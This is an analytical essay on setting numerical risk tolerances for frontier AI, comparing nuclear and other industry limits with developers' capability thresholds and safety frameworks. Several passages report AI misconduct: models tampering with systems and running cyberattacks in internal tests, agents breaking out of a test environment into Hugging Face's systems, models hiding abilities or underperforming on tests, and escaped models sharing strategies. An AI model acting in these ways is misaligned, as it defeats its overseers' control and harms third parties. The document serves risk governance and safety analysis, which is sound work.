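Experts only weakly support basing AI risk thresholds on those of other industries. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 specialists to rate 98 statements in the autumn of 2024, and 166 took part. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), using thresholds from other safety-critical industries scored 0.61, about the same as using expert opinion (0.63) or cost-benefit analysis (0.59). Using the risks people accept in everyday activities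 such as driving scored −0.02. Respondents also tended to agree (0.82) that thresholds from other industries might not be applicable to AI. These views are compatible, since such a threshold may fit AI poorly and still be as good as any available alternative.

### The natural extinction rate

For extinction there is another possible reference, which is how often nature would wipe out humanity without any help from technology. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated it from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of natural extinction is μ, the probability of surviving that long is about

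e^(−200,000μ)

If the annual extinction rate μ were one in 87,000, humanity would have had a 10% chance of surviving this long, so a higher rate would make its survival somewhat lucky. At one in 14,000, the chance would be less than one in a million. The paper concludes that the true rate is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. The longer record of the genus *Homo* lowers the likely limit to one in 870,000, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ a year. The paper considers survivorship bias, the problem behind the anthropic shadow, unlikely to affect these bounds. The bounds also agree with the typical lifespans of related species.

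The limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ borrowed from the NRC is a little under half of that last figure. Their closeness is a coincidence and doesn't support either number. The NRC limit comes from American accident deaths in the 1980s and an official's choice of 0.1%, while the other figure comes from fossil ages.

The natural rate has one clear advantage as a reference, which is that it measures the same harm. Its main weakness is that it is an upper bound based on zero observed events, so the true rate could be far lower. Suppose a government allowed AI an extinction risk of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ a year on the grounds that nature already imposes as much. If the true natural rate were a hundred times lower, AI risk at that limit would raise the total risk about a hundredfold. The AI risk would also add to the natural one. The NRC limited added risk to 0.1% of the existing level, which for the *Homo* bound would be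 about 10⁻⁹ a year.

### Different benefits and imposed risks

People accept a risk partly because of what they get for it. The NRC could compare nuclear power with coal because both produce electricity, and a second goal in its 1986 policy requires nuclear power's risks to society to be comparable to or less than those of competing ways to generate electricity. A frontier model might speed up drug research, write software and help students with their homework, and no existing industry with a known death toll offers that mix of benefits.

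Maritime regulators have tried to correct for differences in benefit between industries. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulators calculated aviation's benefit per death, measured by company revenue, and applied that ratio to shipping. The same method would probably undervalue AI, because revenue leaves out much of the benefit of a scientific discovery. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need a full cost-benefit analysis, since its benefits may not be comparable to any other industry's.

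Such an analysis could lead to a much looser limit. In 1980 the NRC's advisers proposed spending up to $5 million to prevent one early death. At that price, the 4,000 expected deaths a year under the borrowed nuclear limit would cost $20 billion. If AI produced $2 trillion of benefits a year, the same price would justify up to 400,000 expected deaths a year, or a yearly extinction risk of 5 × 10⁻⁵ (one in 20,000). The committee meant its price for deciding whether another safety feature was worth buying, and would surely have objected to this use. Still, counting benefits can raise the tolerable risk a hundredfold, which gives a company an incentive to estimate them generously.

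The other common complaint is that AI developers impose the risk on people who never agreed to it. Drivers and airline passengers choose to travel and get most of the benefit themselves, so everyday risks are a poor guide, which may be why the experts did not favour them. The nuclear rule is a better guide in this respect because the NRC designed it for people living near reactors, many of whom never asked for one. This is a reason to prefer the NRC's 5 × 10⁻⁷ to Starr's 10⁻⁴, which he based on what people accept in ordinary life.

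Even so, a reactor's neighbours can attend a hearing, vote, or if necessary move house. A farmer in Malawi can do none of this about a model trained in California, and may get little benefit from it. If consent is what makes a risk tolerable, a stricter limit only partly makes up for the lack of it. Compensating those affected or giving them a say in the decision would address the complaint more directly.

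### Losses that cannot be made good

After an air crash or a reactor accident, investigators find the cause, engineers change the design and other people carry on, but extinction would leave nobody to do this. The individual limit does not reflect this difference, because one event that kills 8 billion people counts the same as 8 billion separate deaths spread over a very long time.

The advisory committee's power of 1.2 is one way to correct for this, though the committee had reactor accidents in mind, which are far smaller. Under that rule, each death in an extinction counts about 96 times as much as a death on its own, and the limit falls from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to about 5 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

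Counting future people makes a much bigger difference. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) assumes that without extinction, humanity would keep a population of 10 billion for another 1.6 million years, so extinction would eliminate 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life. If the 8 billion people alive today have an average of 40 years left, they would lose 3.2 × 10¹¹ years, which is 50,000 times fewer. Dividing the nuclear limit by 50,000 gives 10⁻¹¹ a year, or once in 100 billion years.

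Few people would try to base a licensing system on that number. It is about 100,000 times lower than the best upper bound on natural extinction risk, and no conceivable test could support it. The same accounting would also have to give a model credit, possibly enormous, for making extinction less likely in other ways, such as helping to stop a pandemic. The objection is still sound within its scope, because other industries set their limits for accidents that society survives and made no allowance for one that it does not. A borrowed limit is therefore much easier to defend for an attack that kills a thousand people than for human extinction.

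### Who may choose

The NRC's advisers called setting safety criteria a predominantly social and political task and kept it separate from the technical task of estimating risk. Congress had given the NRC a legal mandate to set the criteria. The NRC held workshops with industry, universities and public interest groups, and published its proposal for comment before adopting it. Residents who disliked the 0.1% figure knew who had chosen it and could object, although this process did not make the figure right.

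Koessler and colleagues and Campos and colleagues agree that regulators should set the tolerable level of risk from AI. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues firmly opposed companies setting it alone (−1.43), or setting it for now and handing over to governments later (−1.03). They were mildly against governments setting it alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08), and they strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54). The respondents were specialists, nearly a third of them in the United States, and they rated input from the general public (0.66) well below that from academic and research institutions (1.43). A survey of the people who would bear the risk might give different results.

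A national regulator can accept a risk on behalf of the people who live near the power plants it oversees, but an engineered pandemic would cross borders, and no international body has the authority to accept that risk for everyone. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Each company could define those thresholds by what a model can do, without giving a probability of harm. Campos and colleagues suggest that until regulators act, developers should consult the public and then publish an explicit risk tolerance. Each developer would still be choosing its own limit, but outsiders could compare it with the one-in-two-million risk that the NRC allows for a reactor's neighbours.

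## Comparing a model with the world without it

A frontier model has no incumbent, but an analyst can make one up by imagining the same world without it. Marginal risk is the harm expected with the model minus the harm expected without it:

ΔR = R_with − R_without

Suppose attackers would kill an average of 100 people a year without the model and 110 with it. The model's marginal risk is then 10 deaths a year. Marginal risk could also be negative, since a model that helps attackers may help doctors and the police even more.

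A developer that tolerates a 10% increase in risk is applying the relative target for cars, with k at 1.1 and R_without as the reference rate. For a robotaxi, k can be below 1 because the car replaces human driving. But a model mostly adds to existing dangers, so k limits how much worse it may make them. The bigger difference is that nobody has measured R_without or settled which world without the model it describes. Ziosi and colleagues note that mature industries judge risk against a stable baseline, while AI developers use several different ones.

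### Ordinary tools and the year 2023

The most direct baseline is people using ordinary tools. In a human-uplift study, evaluators compare how well people do an attack-related task with the model and without it. According to Raman, Madkour and colleagues in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the alternative for biological and cyber risks is typically an internet search. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses traditional attack methods as its baseline, splits an attack into seven steps and examines what AI adds to each.

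Uplift studies measure performance on tasks, and analysts need a separate risk model to convert that into expected damage. The result also depends on what counts as an ordinary tool. Search engines now display answers written by AI, so volunteers allowed only a search engine could still get help from a model. That help would shrink the measured uplift, even though AI had become no less useful to an attacker.

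Using the AI available at a fixed date as the baseline avoids this problem. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns new biological or chemical weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means. This comparison measures everything that AI models from any developer have added since then.

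The 2023 baseline still includes any help attackers already got from GPT-4, which was released in March of that year. It also gets harder to reconstruct over time. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, attacks become easier for reasons unrelated to AI, and an analyst who compares today's attackers with those of 2023 could attribute the whole increase in their capability to AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) raises a similar objection to fixed baselines. It adds that a developer who keeps to one could fall behind competitors who proceed with weaker safeguards.

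### Earlier models and competitors' models

Evaluators can compare a new model with the developer's previous one fairly easily, because they can run the same tests on both. Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), give the example of the UK AI Security Institute's 2024 evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This comparison reveals sudden jumps in ability well, but it leaves out any danger the earlier model already posed.

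Raman and colleagues object most strongly to this baseline for open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. A developer cannot withdraw published weights the way it can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, so each release permanently raises the baseline for the next. They call this "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". They also warn that using existing models of any kind as the baseline could make risk grow exponentially.

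A comparison with competitors' models measures what a release adds to the models that people can already use. It can miss risk that several releases create together. For example, Meta puts a model in its critical category only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies release equally capable models, and either model is enough for an attack, the attack could happen with only one of them. Neither model is therefore critical, even though the attack would have been impossible if neither company had released its model. According to the excerpts in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Meta's lower categories depend on the amount of uplift, so they might still include both models.

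By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. The table gives the wording in force in October 2025, except for Anthropic's, which comes from its July 2026 policy.

| Developer | What it compares a new model with |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Publicly available research and existing tools, such as internet search |
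| Microsoft | Available tools and information, including open-weights models |
| Meta | A world without this particular model |
| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models with similar abilities and weaker security |
| OpenAI | Another developer's model that lacks comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic | The best models of 2023 for one weapons threshold; competitors' models when deciding whether to proceed |

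OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework containing its competitor clause remains the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind once said its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones, but removed that line in September 2025.

Anthropic's position has changed the most. In 2023 it said it might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 its policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to bring its own models' risk down to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors do.

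In exchange, Anthropic has promised to publish regular reports on the absolute risk that remains from each threat. It will say when its models pose significant risk, even if its contribution to the total is small. If a marginal argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

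Anthropic's two promises to delay a dangerous model also depend on its rivals. They apply if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if every competitor with a similar model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If one close rival is careless, neither promise applies, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause. Both promises concern models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic says it has met that threshold, based on the models it expects to build rather than its current ones, so the promises could matter soon.

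### Ten releases that each pass

Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each adds 10% to the risk left by the last. Every one of them passes a test that allows a 10% increase, but together they multiply the risk by

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

If the baseline were fixed before the first release, the second model would fail, because two 10% increases compound to 21%. If six developers each released two models a year, and each model raised the risk by 10%, the risk would triple in one year and rise about tenfold in two. This assumes that every release uses its full allowance and that nobody improves the defences, so it illustrates a flaw in the rule rather than forecasting the risk. The Frontier Model Forum calls this problem "risk creep".

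A stricter limit would be very hard to enforce. To keep the total increase over ten releases within 10%, each model could add just under 1%. Suppose 20% of volunteers complete a dangerous task with the existing models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 22%, a 10% increase, at the usual 95% confidence level, researchers would need about 6,500 people in each group. To detect a rise to 20.2%, a 1% increase, they would need about 630,000. Raman and colleagues give a 10% gain on a single measure, such as accuracy, as an example of a change that evaluators might detect but not consider significant. They sensibly want developers to treat small gains as a reason for more testing, but the test has to be large enough to detect those gains.

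*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) traces the problem to a choice between two baselines. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern systems, for instance by assuming 2023 technology, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers do not consistently specify which they use. Under a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state their baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and be ready to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

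The next step is to report both comparisons. Suppose 10% of volunteers complete the task with 2023 tools, 28% with the best existing model and 30% with the new one. The new model adds 2 percentage points over the best existing model, and AI as a whole has added 20 over 2023 tools. A company deciding whether to release the new model needs the first figure, while a government deciding whether the industry has added too much risk needs the second. Researchers could get both from one study by adding a third group of volunteers.

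### Easier to measure

Marginal risk can be meaningful even when the absolute probability of a catastrophe is very uncertain, a practical advantage that Williams and colleagues accept despite their criticisms. If a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 12%, it raises the risk by 20% whether there is one attempt a decade or a hundred, because the number of attempts cancels out. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI systems that replace an existing process. Evaluators often cannot establish the right answers needed to score either the old process or the new one, so they compare the two directly.

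The same cancellation means that a percentage increase cannot show whether the risk is tolerable. If the starting risk is one in a million a year, a 20% increase adds 2 × 10⁻⁷. If it is 1% a year, the same increase adds 2 × 10⁻³, which is twenty times a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, and the starting risk alone was already a hundred times that tolerance. A developer should therefore state the increase as an added probability per year, together with its best estimate of the total risk. Either estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten, but a percentage alone is compatible with almost any level of risk.

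Even a rating in words can show a trend that separate comparisons would miss. In August 2026 Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The rating covers hazards such as models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic cited recent security incidents, including cyberattacks that three of its models carried out during internal tests.

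### If an equal model is already available

Developers also argue that withholding a model, or guarding it closely, achieves little if people can get an equally dangerous one elsewhere. A terrorist who can download such a model does not need to get past another company's safeguards, and those safeguards inconvenience honest biologists. Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research.

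OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions for using this argument to adjust its requirements. The company must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. The last condition would still allow a large reduction in safeguards. If a rival blocked 40% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could go from blocking 99% to blocking 41% and still meet it. The limit on overall risk should rule that out, but OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase.

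Williams and colleagues identify three conditions for the total risk from deliberate misuse to stay the same. First, attackers must know that the rival's model can help them, and they may have heard only of a more famous one. Second, they must be able to switch easily, although running an open model can take hardware and skill. Third, the two models must be no more useful together than either is alone, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely because models have different strengths. Accidental harm from bad medical advice, by contrast, grows with the number of people who receive it, so a second chatbot that gives such advice does more damage even if it is identical to the first.

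The developer also has to know that the other model is as capable and less well protected. Companies keep many of their safeguards secret, and they struggle to judge how capable even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that required them.

Other industries mostly reject this kind of excuse. An aircraft manufacturer would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules by arguing that a competitor's aircraft had killed more people. Williams and colleagues find a partial precedent in biology, where one more laboratory working on a widely studied virus may add little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated. They also describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two of them would have been enough to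 cause the worker's disease. Each mine owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet some courts would hold all five liable.

The availability argument is strongest when the rival model has open weights and attackers already know how to use it, because nobody can withdraw it. The argument is much weaker when the rival model is closed, because its developer could soon fix or withdraw it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow comparison with open models when a company sets its security measures, but Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether the same applies to safety measures.

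### Loss of control

For loss of control, the comparison with a world before AI gives almost no help. Without AI there is no AI to lose control of, so R_without is zero:

ΔR = R_with − 0 = R_with

If the risk without the model is zero, the marginal risk is the whole risk, and the analyst must still estimate its absolute probability, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. A limit on the percentage increase also fails, because 10% more than zero is still zero, so no model with any risk could pass.

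Using competitors' models as the baseline does produce a number above zero, but it offers little reassurance. Suppose each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping control. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99² = 1.99%

The second developer has nearly doubled the risk, because each model can escape separately. It cannot argue that the danger was already there, as it might about a terrorist who needs only one model. If both models share a flaw, they may tend to fail together, which would bring the total risk closer to 1%. But Williams and colleagues point out that escaped models could amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies.

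Developers therefore have to argue about the absolute risk directly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does this for misalignment, in which a model acts on aims that its developer did not intend. It bases its overall assessment on separate claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. A different section covers automated AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to manage it. The research organisation METR had access to confidential data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. "Low" is a judgement about the total risk, but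 a regulator with a limit of 10⁻⁴ a year could not tell from it whether the models met that limit.

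## Limits on hazards in place of limits on harm

A hazard-based target controls harm indirectly, by limiting a condition that comes before it. Suppose a disaster can happen only after a particular hazard, and the hazard leads to disaster with a probability of at most c. Then

P(disaster) ≤ P(hazard) × c

If at most a fraction c of hazards end in disaster, keeping the chance of the hazard within t/c keeps the chance of disaster within a tolerance t. For example, if t is one in a million a year and c is one in a hundred, the hazard can happen once in 10,000 years. This limit is a hundred times the limit on disasters, so confirming that it is met takes a hundredth of the experience.

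The method needs a believable value for c. A regulator who knows nothing about c has to assume that it is 1, which makes the limit on the hazard as strict as the limit on the disaster. If the disaster can also happen without the hazard, with combined probability b across all other routes, the limit on the hazard falls to (t − b)/c. If b is larger than t, no limit on the hazard is strict enough.

### Core damage in a reactor

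In 1980, the nuclear regulator's advisory committee proposed goals that included limits on "hazard states", a series of increasingly serious conditions inside a reactor. According to the NRC history, each limit paired a level that the plant must not exceed with a lower one that it should aim for. The goal for large-scale fuel melting was 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. The committee proposed a separate limit on the chance that a melt, once it had happened, would release a large amount of radioactive material.

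The committee split the limit in two because it doubted that anyone could show, with very high confidence, that melts were much rarer than 10⁻⁴. Sabotage, earthquakes and several failures at once were too hard to analyse. So it asked for a containment that would probably hold if the fuel melted, instead of asking engineers to prove that melts were even rarer.

The NRC's later limit on the risk to a plant's neighbours, 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, shows how the steps fit together. If melts happen at 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, then c, the chance that a melt kills a given neighbour, can be at most

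(5 × 10⁻⁷) / 10⁻⁴ = 0.005

or one in 200. Suppose that one melt in ten leads to a large release. Large releases then happen at 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, and each may kill a given neighbour with a probability of at most one in 20. Engineers can study each of these steps separately, by testing pumps, calculating the pressure that a containment can withstand, and modelling how a plume would spread.

The hazard also happens often enough to have something like a reference rate. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The rate is therefore about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, two and a half times the committee's goal. This is a crude check, because the figure mixes very different designs and the three reactors at Fukushima failed together. But the record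 is far too short to confirm a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

### Capability thresholds at three companies

For AI developers, the hazard is usually something a model can do. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy, from July, as current on 2 December. The policy has three thresholds besides the one for new biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses one of them if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known types of these weapons. Another covers models that people rely on so heavily that sabotage by them could raise the odds of a later catastrophe.

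The threshold for automated research is the most exact. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automation. Both conditions describe research, and Anthropic attaches no probability of harm to them. It also concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that any developer in the industry whose model has crossed one make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. The original policy was firmer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

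OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the rules in California and the EU, sorts capabilities into three tiers. A model reaches the middle biological tier if it gives a novice meaningfully more help than the tools available in 2021. Anthropic gives the AI of 2023 as an example of a baseline, so the two companies could measure different amounts of uplift from the same model.

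Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. Version 3.1, released in April, added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the addition but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers both kinds of level for the company's most powerful model. Google at first withheld that model from the public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

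### One threshold, from test to release

The best-documented case of a model crossing a threshold involves OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

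OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. It had come to that conclusion the night before. It stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

In later tests, Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for turning known flaws into attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Working with experts, it also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and said that Astra's safeguards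 "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release, with the most advanced cyber abilities initially limited to a small group of testers.

The threshold led OpenAI to delay parts of the model's development, add safeguards and restrict access, all in less than a month. But none of the published steps includes an estimate of the probability of severe harm or a limit on it.

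The closest available measure is a refusal rate. In tests with requests designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol refused 59%. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also has software that looks for abuse and stricter rules for accounts it considers risky. The refusal rate is therefore not a substitute for c, which also depends on how many attackers try, how persistent they are, what the other safeguards catch and how much damage a successful attack would do.

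This is where the comparison with core damage breaks down. A reactor's fuel is intact almost all the time, so limiting how often it melts limits the harm. Once a model has a dangerous ability, every copy has it for as long as the model is in use. P(hazard) is then 1, and the inequality shrinks to

P(disaster) ≤ c

so c itself has to be below the tolerance. A developer that holds such a model back does limit the hazard. A developer that releases it with safeguards is relying entirely on a small c, and nuclear engineers calculate theirs, while AI companies mostly describe theirs in words.

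The section headings of Anthropic's August risk report describe likelihoods in words that fit very different levels of risk. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that it has failed to notice severe, pervasive misalignment, and "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. If those phrases mean 5% and 60%, the chance of catastrophe by this route is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. If they mean 0.1% and 80%, it is 0.02%, a hundred times lower.

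The value of c can also change while the model stays the same, because attackers learn, equipment gets cheaper and defenders fix flaws. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that ten of twelve companies made almost no commitment to track such changes outside their own models.

### Acceptance criteria in law

A company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories must decide in advance what would make a risk acceptable. They normally define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and may add estimates of risk to the tiers. They must also leave a safety margin, because a model's abilities can improve after testing, tests can miss some of what it can do, and people may get round the safeguards. If a risk is not acceptable, the company must reduce it before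 going ahead, or restrict or withdraw the model.

The code lets the company set both the acceptable level and the size of the margin. A margin would be easy to express if the tolerance were a number, t. A developer whose estimate might be ten times too low should then aim for a tenth of t. When the limit is a capability tier, the company has to judge how early to act. OpenAI, for example, treated Astra as over a threshold because it could not rule that out.

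Astra may have created a problem under these rules. OpenAI defines its highest cyber tier the same way as its Critical threshold, so Astra has reached the top tier. The framework OpenAI published in May has no higher cyber tier, and the company would presumably have to add one.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but neither the Act nor California's SB 53 sets an acceptable probability of catastrophe. California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since a prosecutor could more easily prove that a developer had broken a numerical limit than a promise to act "as appropriate".

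### Working back from a tolerable risk

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues proposed a way to connect capability thresholds to harm. A company or, preferably, a regulator first decides how much risk is tolerable. Analysts then model how a capability could lead to harm and set the capability threshold at the level where the risk would exceed that limit. They also work out which safeguards would bring the risk back down. Developers can then make day-to-day decisions by testing for the capability, without estimating the risk each time.

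Suppose the tolerance for an attack that kills more than 50 people is 10⁻⁴ a year, and ten groups a year seriously attempt one. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Each group's chance of success may then be at most

10⁻⁴ / 10 = 10⁻⁵

The capability threshold should be set where a model without safeguards would raise a group's chance of success to one in 100,000. If a new model would raise it to one in 1,000, the safeguards have to stop 99 groups out of 100. A developer could try to test whether safeguards meet this target, which applies to groups of attackers that may each make hundreds of requests. If analysts later found that a hundred groups were trying, the limit for each group would drop to one in a million, and the capability threshold would have to drop too.

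Koessler and colleagues expect that setting a limit in advance will make it harder for a company that already has a valuable model to decide that whatever risk the model carries must be acceptable. They also warn that the company may then produce a conveniently low risk estimate. In driving, crash reports and mileage limit how far anyone can skew an estimate, but no similar data exist to check an estimate of the number of would-be bioterrorists. Partly for this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions rather than settle them automatically, at least until the estimates improve.

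Since then, companies have widely adopted capability thresholds without publishing the tolerances that were supposed to come first. OpenAI now estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but gives no figure for that level in its account of how it accepts risk. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". Such statements show that someone made a decision, but not what level of risk would have changed it.

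### The ratings and MIRI's criticism

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated twelve company frameworks in December 2025. Their overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on each of the 65 criteria would have scored 54%. Meta scored highest on risk tolerance, with 22%.

Some companies had described the outcome they wanted to avoid. xAI specified more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage, and OpenAI specified thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. None of the twelve combined a severity with a probability. None set a numerical standard for the safeguards on a released model, such as a success rate below 1% for attempts to bypass them, and none adequately justified the claim that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep risk within a stated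 tolerance.

The scores are harsh partly because SaferAI's raters measured the companies against SaferAI's own framework, which draws on industries with decades of practice. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The raters scored written commitments, which may differ from what a company does, and the three leading developers have all published new documents since. Still, whether a framework contains a probability is a factual question, and the newer documents do not clearly contain one.

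In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks from December 2023 to March 2025. They found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after all its safeguards, or described a process for estimating that risk. They wrote the paper for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about advanced AI, but they speak only for themselves.

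Their objections apply to every term in the inequality. Tests can miss a capability, so the hazard may be present when the company thinks it is absent. A test shows the least that a model can do, and a more skilled user might get more out of the model. A capable model might also hide its abilities. Safeguards can fail soon after release, so c may be larger than the company believes. A list of foreseeable dangers leaves out b, the routes to disaster that nobody has thought of. Collman and colleagues want developers to quantify all of this, including the unknown routes, even if the number is a guess.

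Some of this is now out of date. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and Google's report on Argon has a section on whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed. The point about unknown routes still seems right. Nearly every company in the SaferAI ratings scored zero for looking for new kinds of risk, and none scored above 10%.

A guess about unknown dangers may be worth little, since a company could simply write down one in a million. Collman and colleagues reply that outsiders could then challenge the number, which they cannot do with an unstated assumption. This is a good argument for publishing estimates, and it does not depend on their view that superintelligence would most likely end in disaster. It is a weaker argument for letting the estimates decide whether a model goes ahead, because a regulator would have little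 basis for choosing between a developer's one in a million and a critic's one in ten.

The developers' best answer is that they can act on a capability threshold today. OpenAI restricted work on Astra as soon as it could not rule out a dangerous ability, without waiting for an estimate of the yearly number of cyberattacks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive also rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build, test and restrict their models. On the day he published the essay, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep pace, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

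Amodei is right that the probability is not fixed, but a risk that people can change still has a size at any given time. A driver's chance of crashing, for example, depends on speed, alcohol and the condition of the brakes. Capability thresholds are good for deciding when a developer should stop, but much worse for deciding when it should start again. OpenAI resumed its largest training run on 28 August, after meeting new safety and security requirements that it had written itself. Without a risk tolerance, nobody outside the company could say whether those requirements were too weak or stricter than necessary.

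### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Like the cyberattacks by Anthropic's models, this caused no mass harm. But for loss of control, an agent crossing a boundary set by its developer is perhaps the closest equivalent to a damaged reactor core. Nuclear regulators call smaller reactor failures precursors and estimate how likely each one was to end in core damage.

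Precursors could be used in the same way for AI:

catastrophes per agent-hour = escapes per agent-hour × chance that an escape leads to catastrophe

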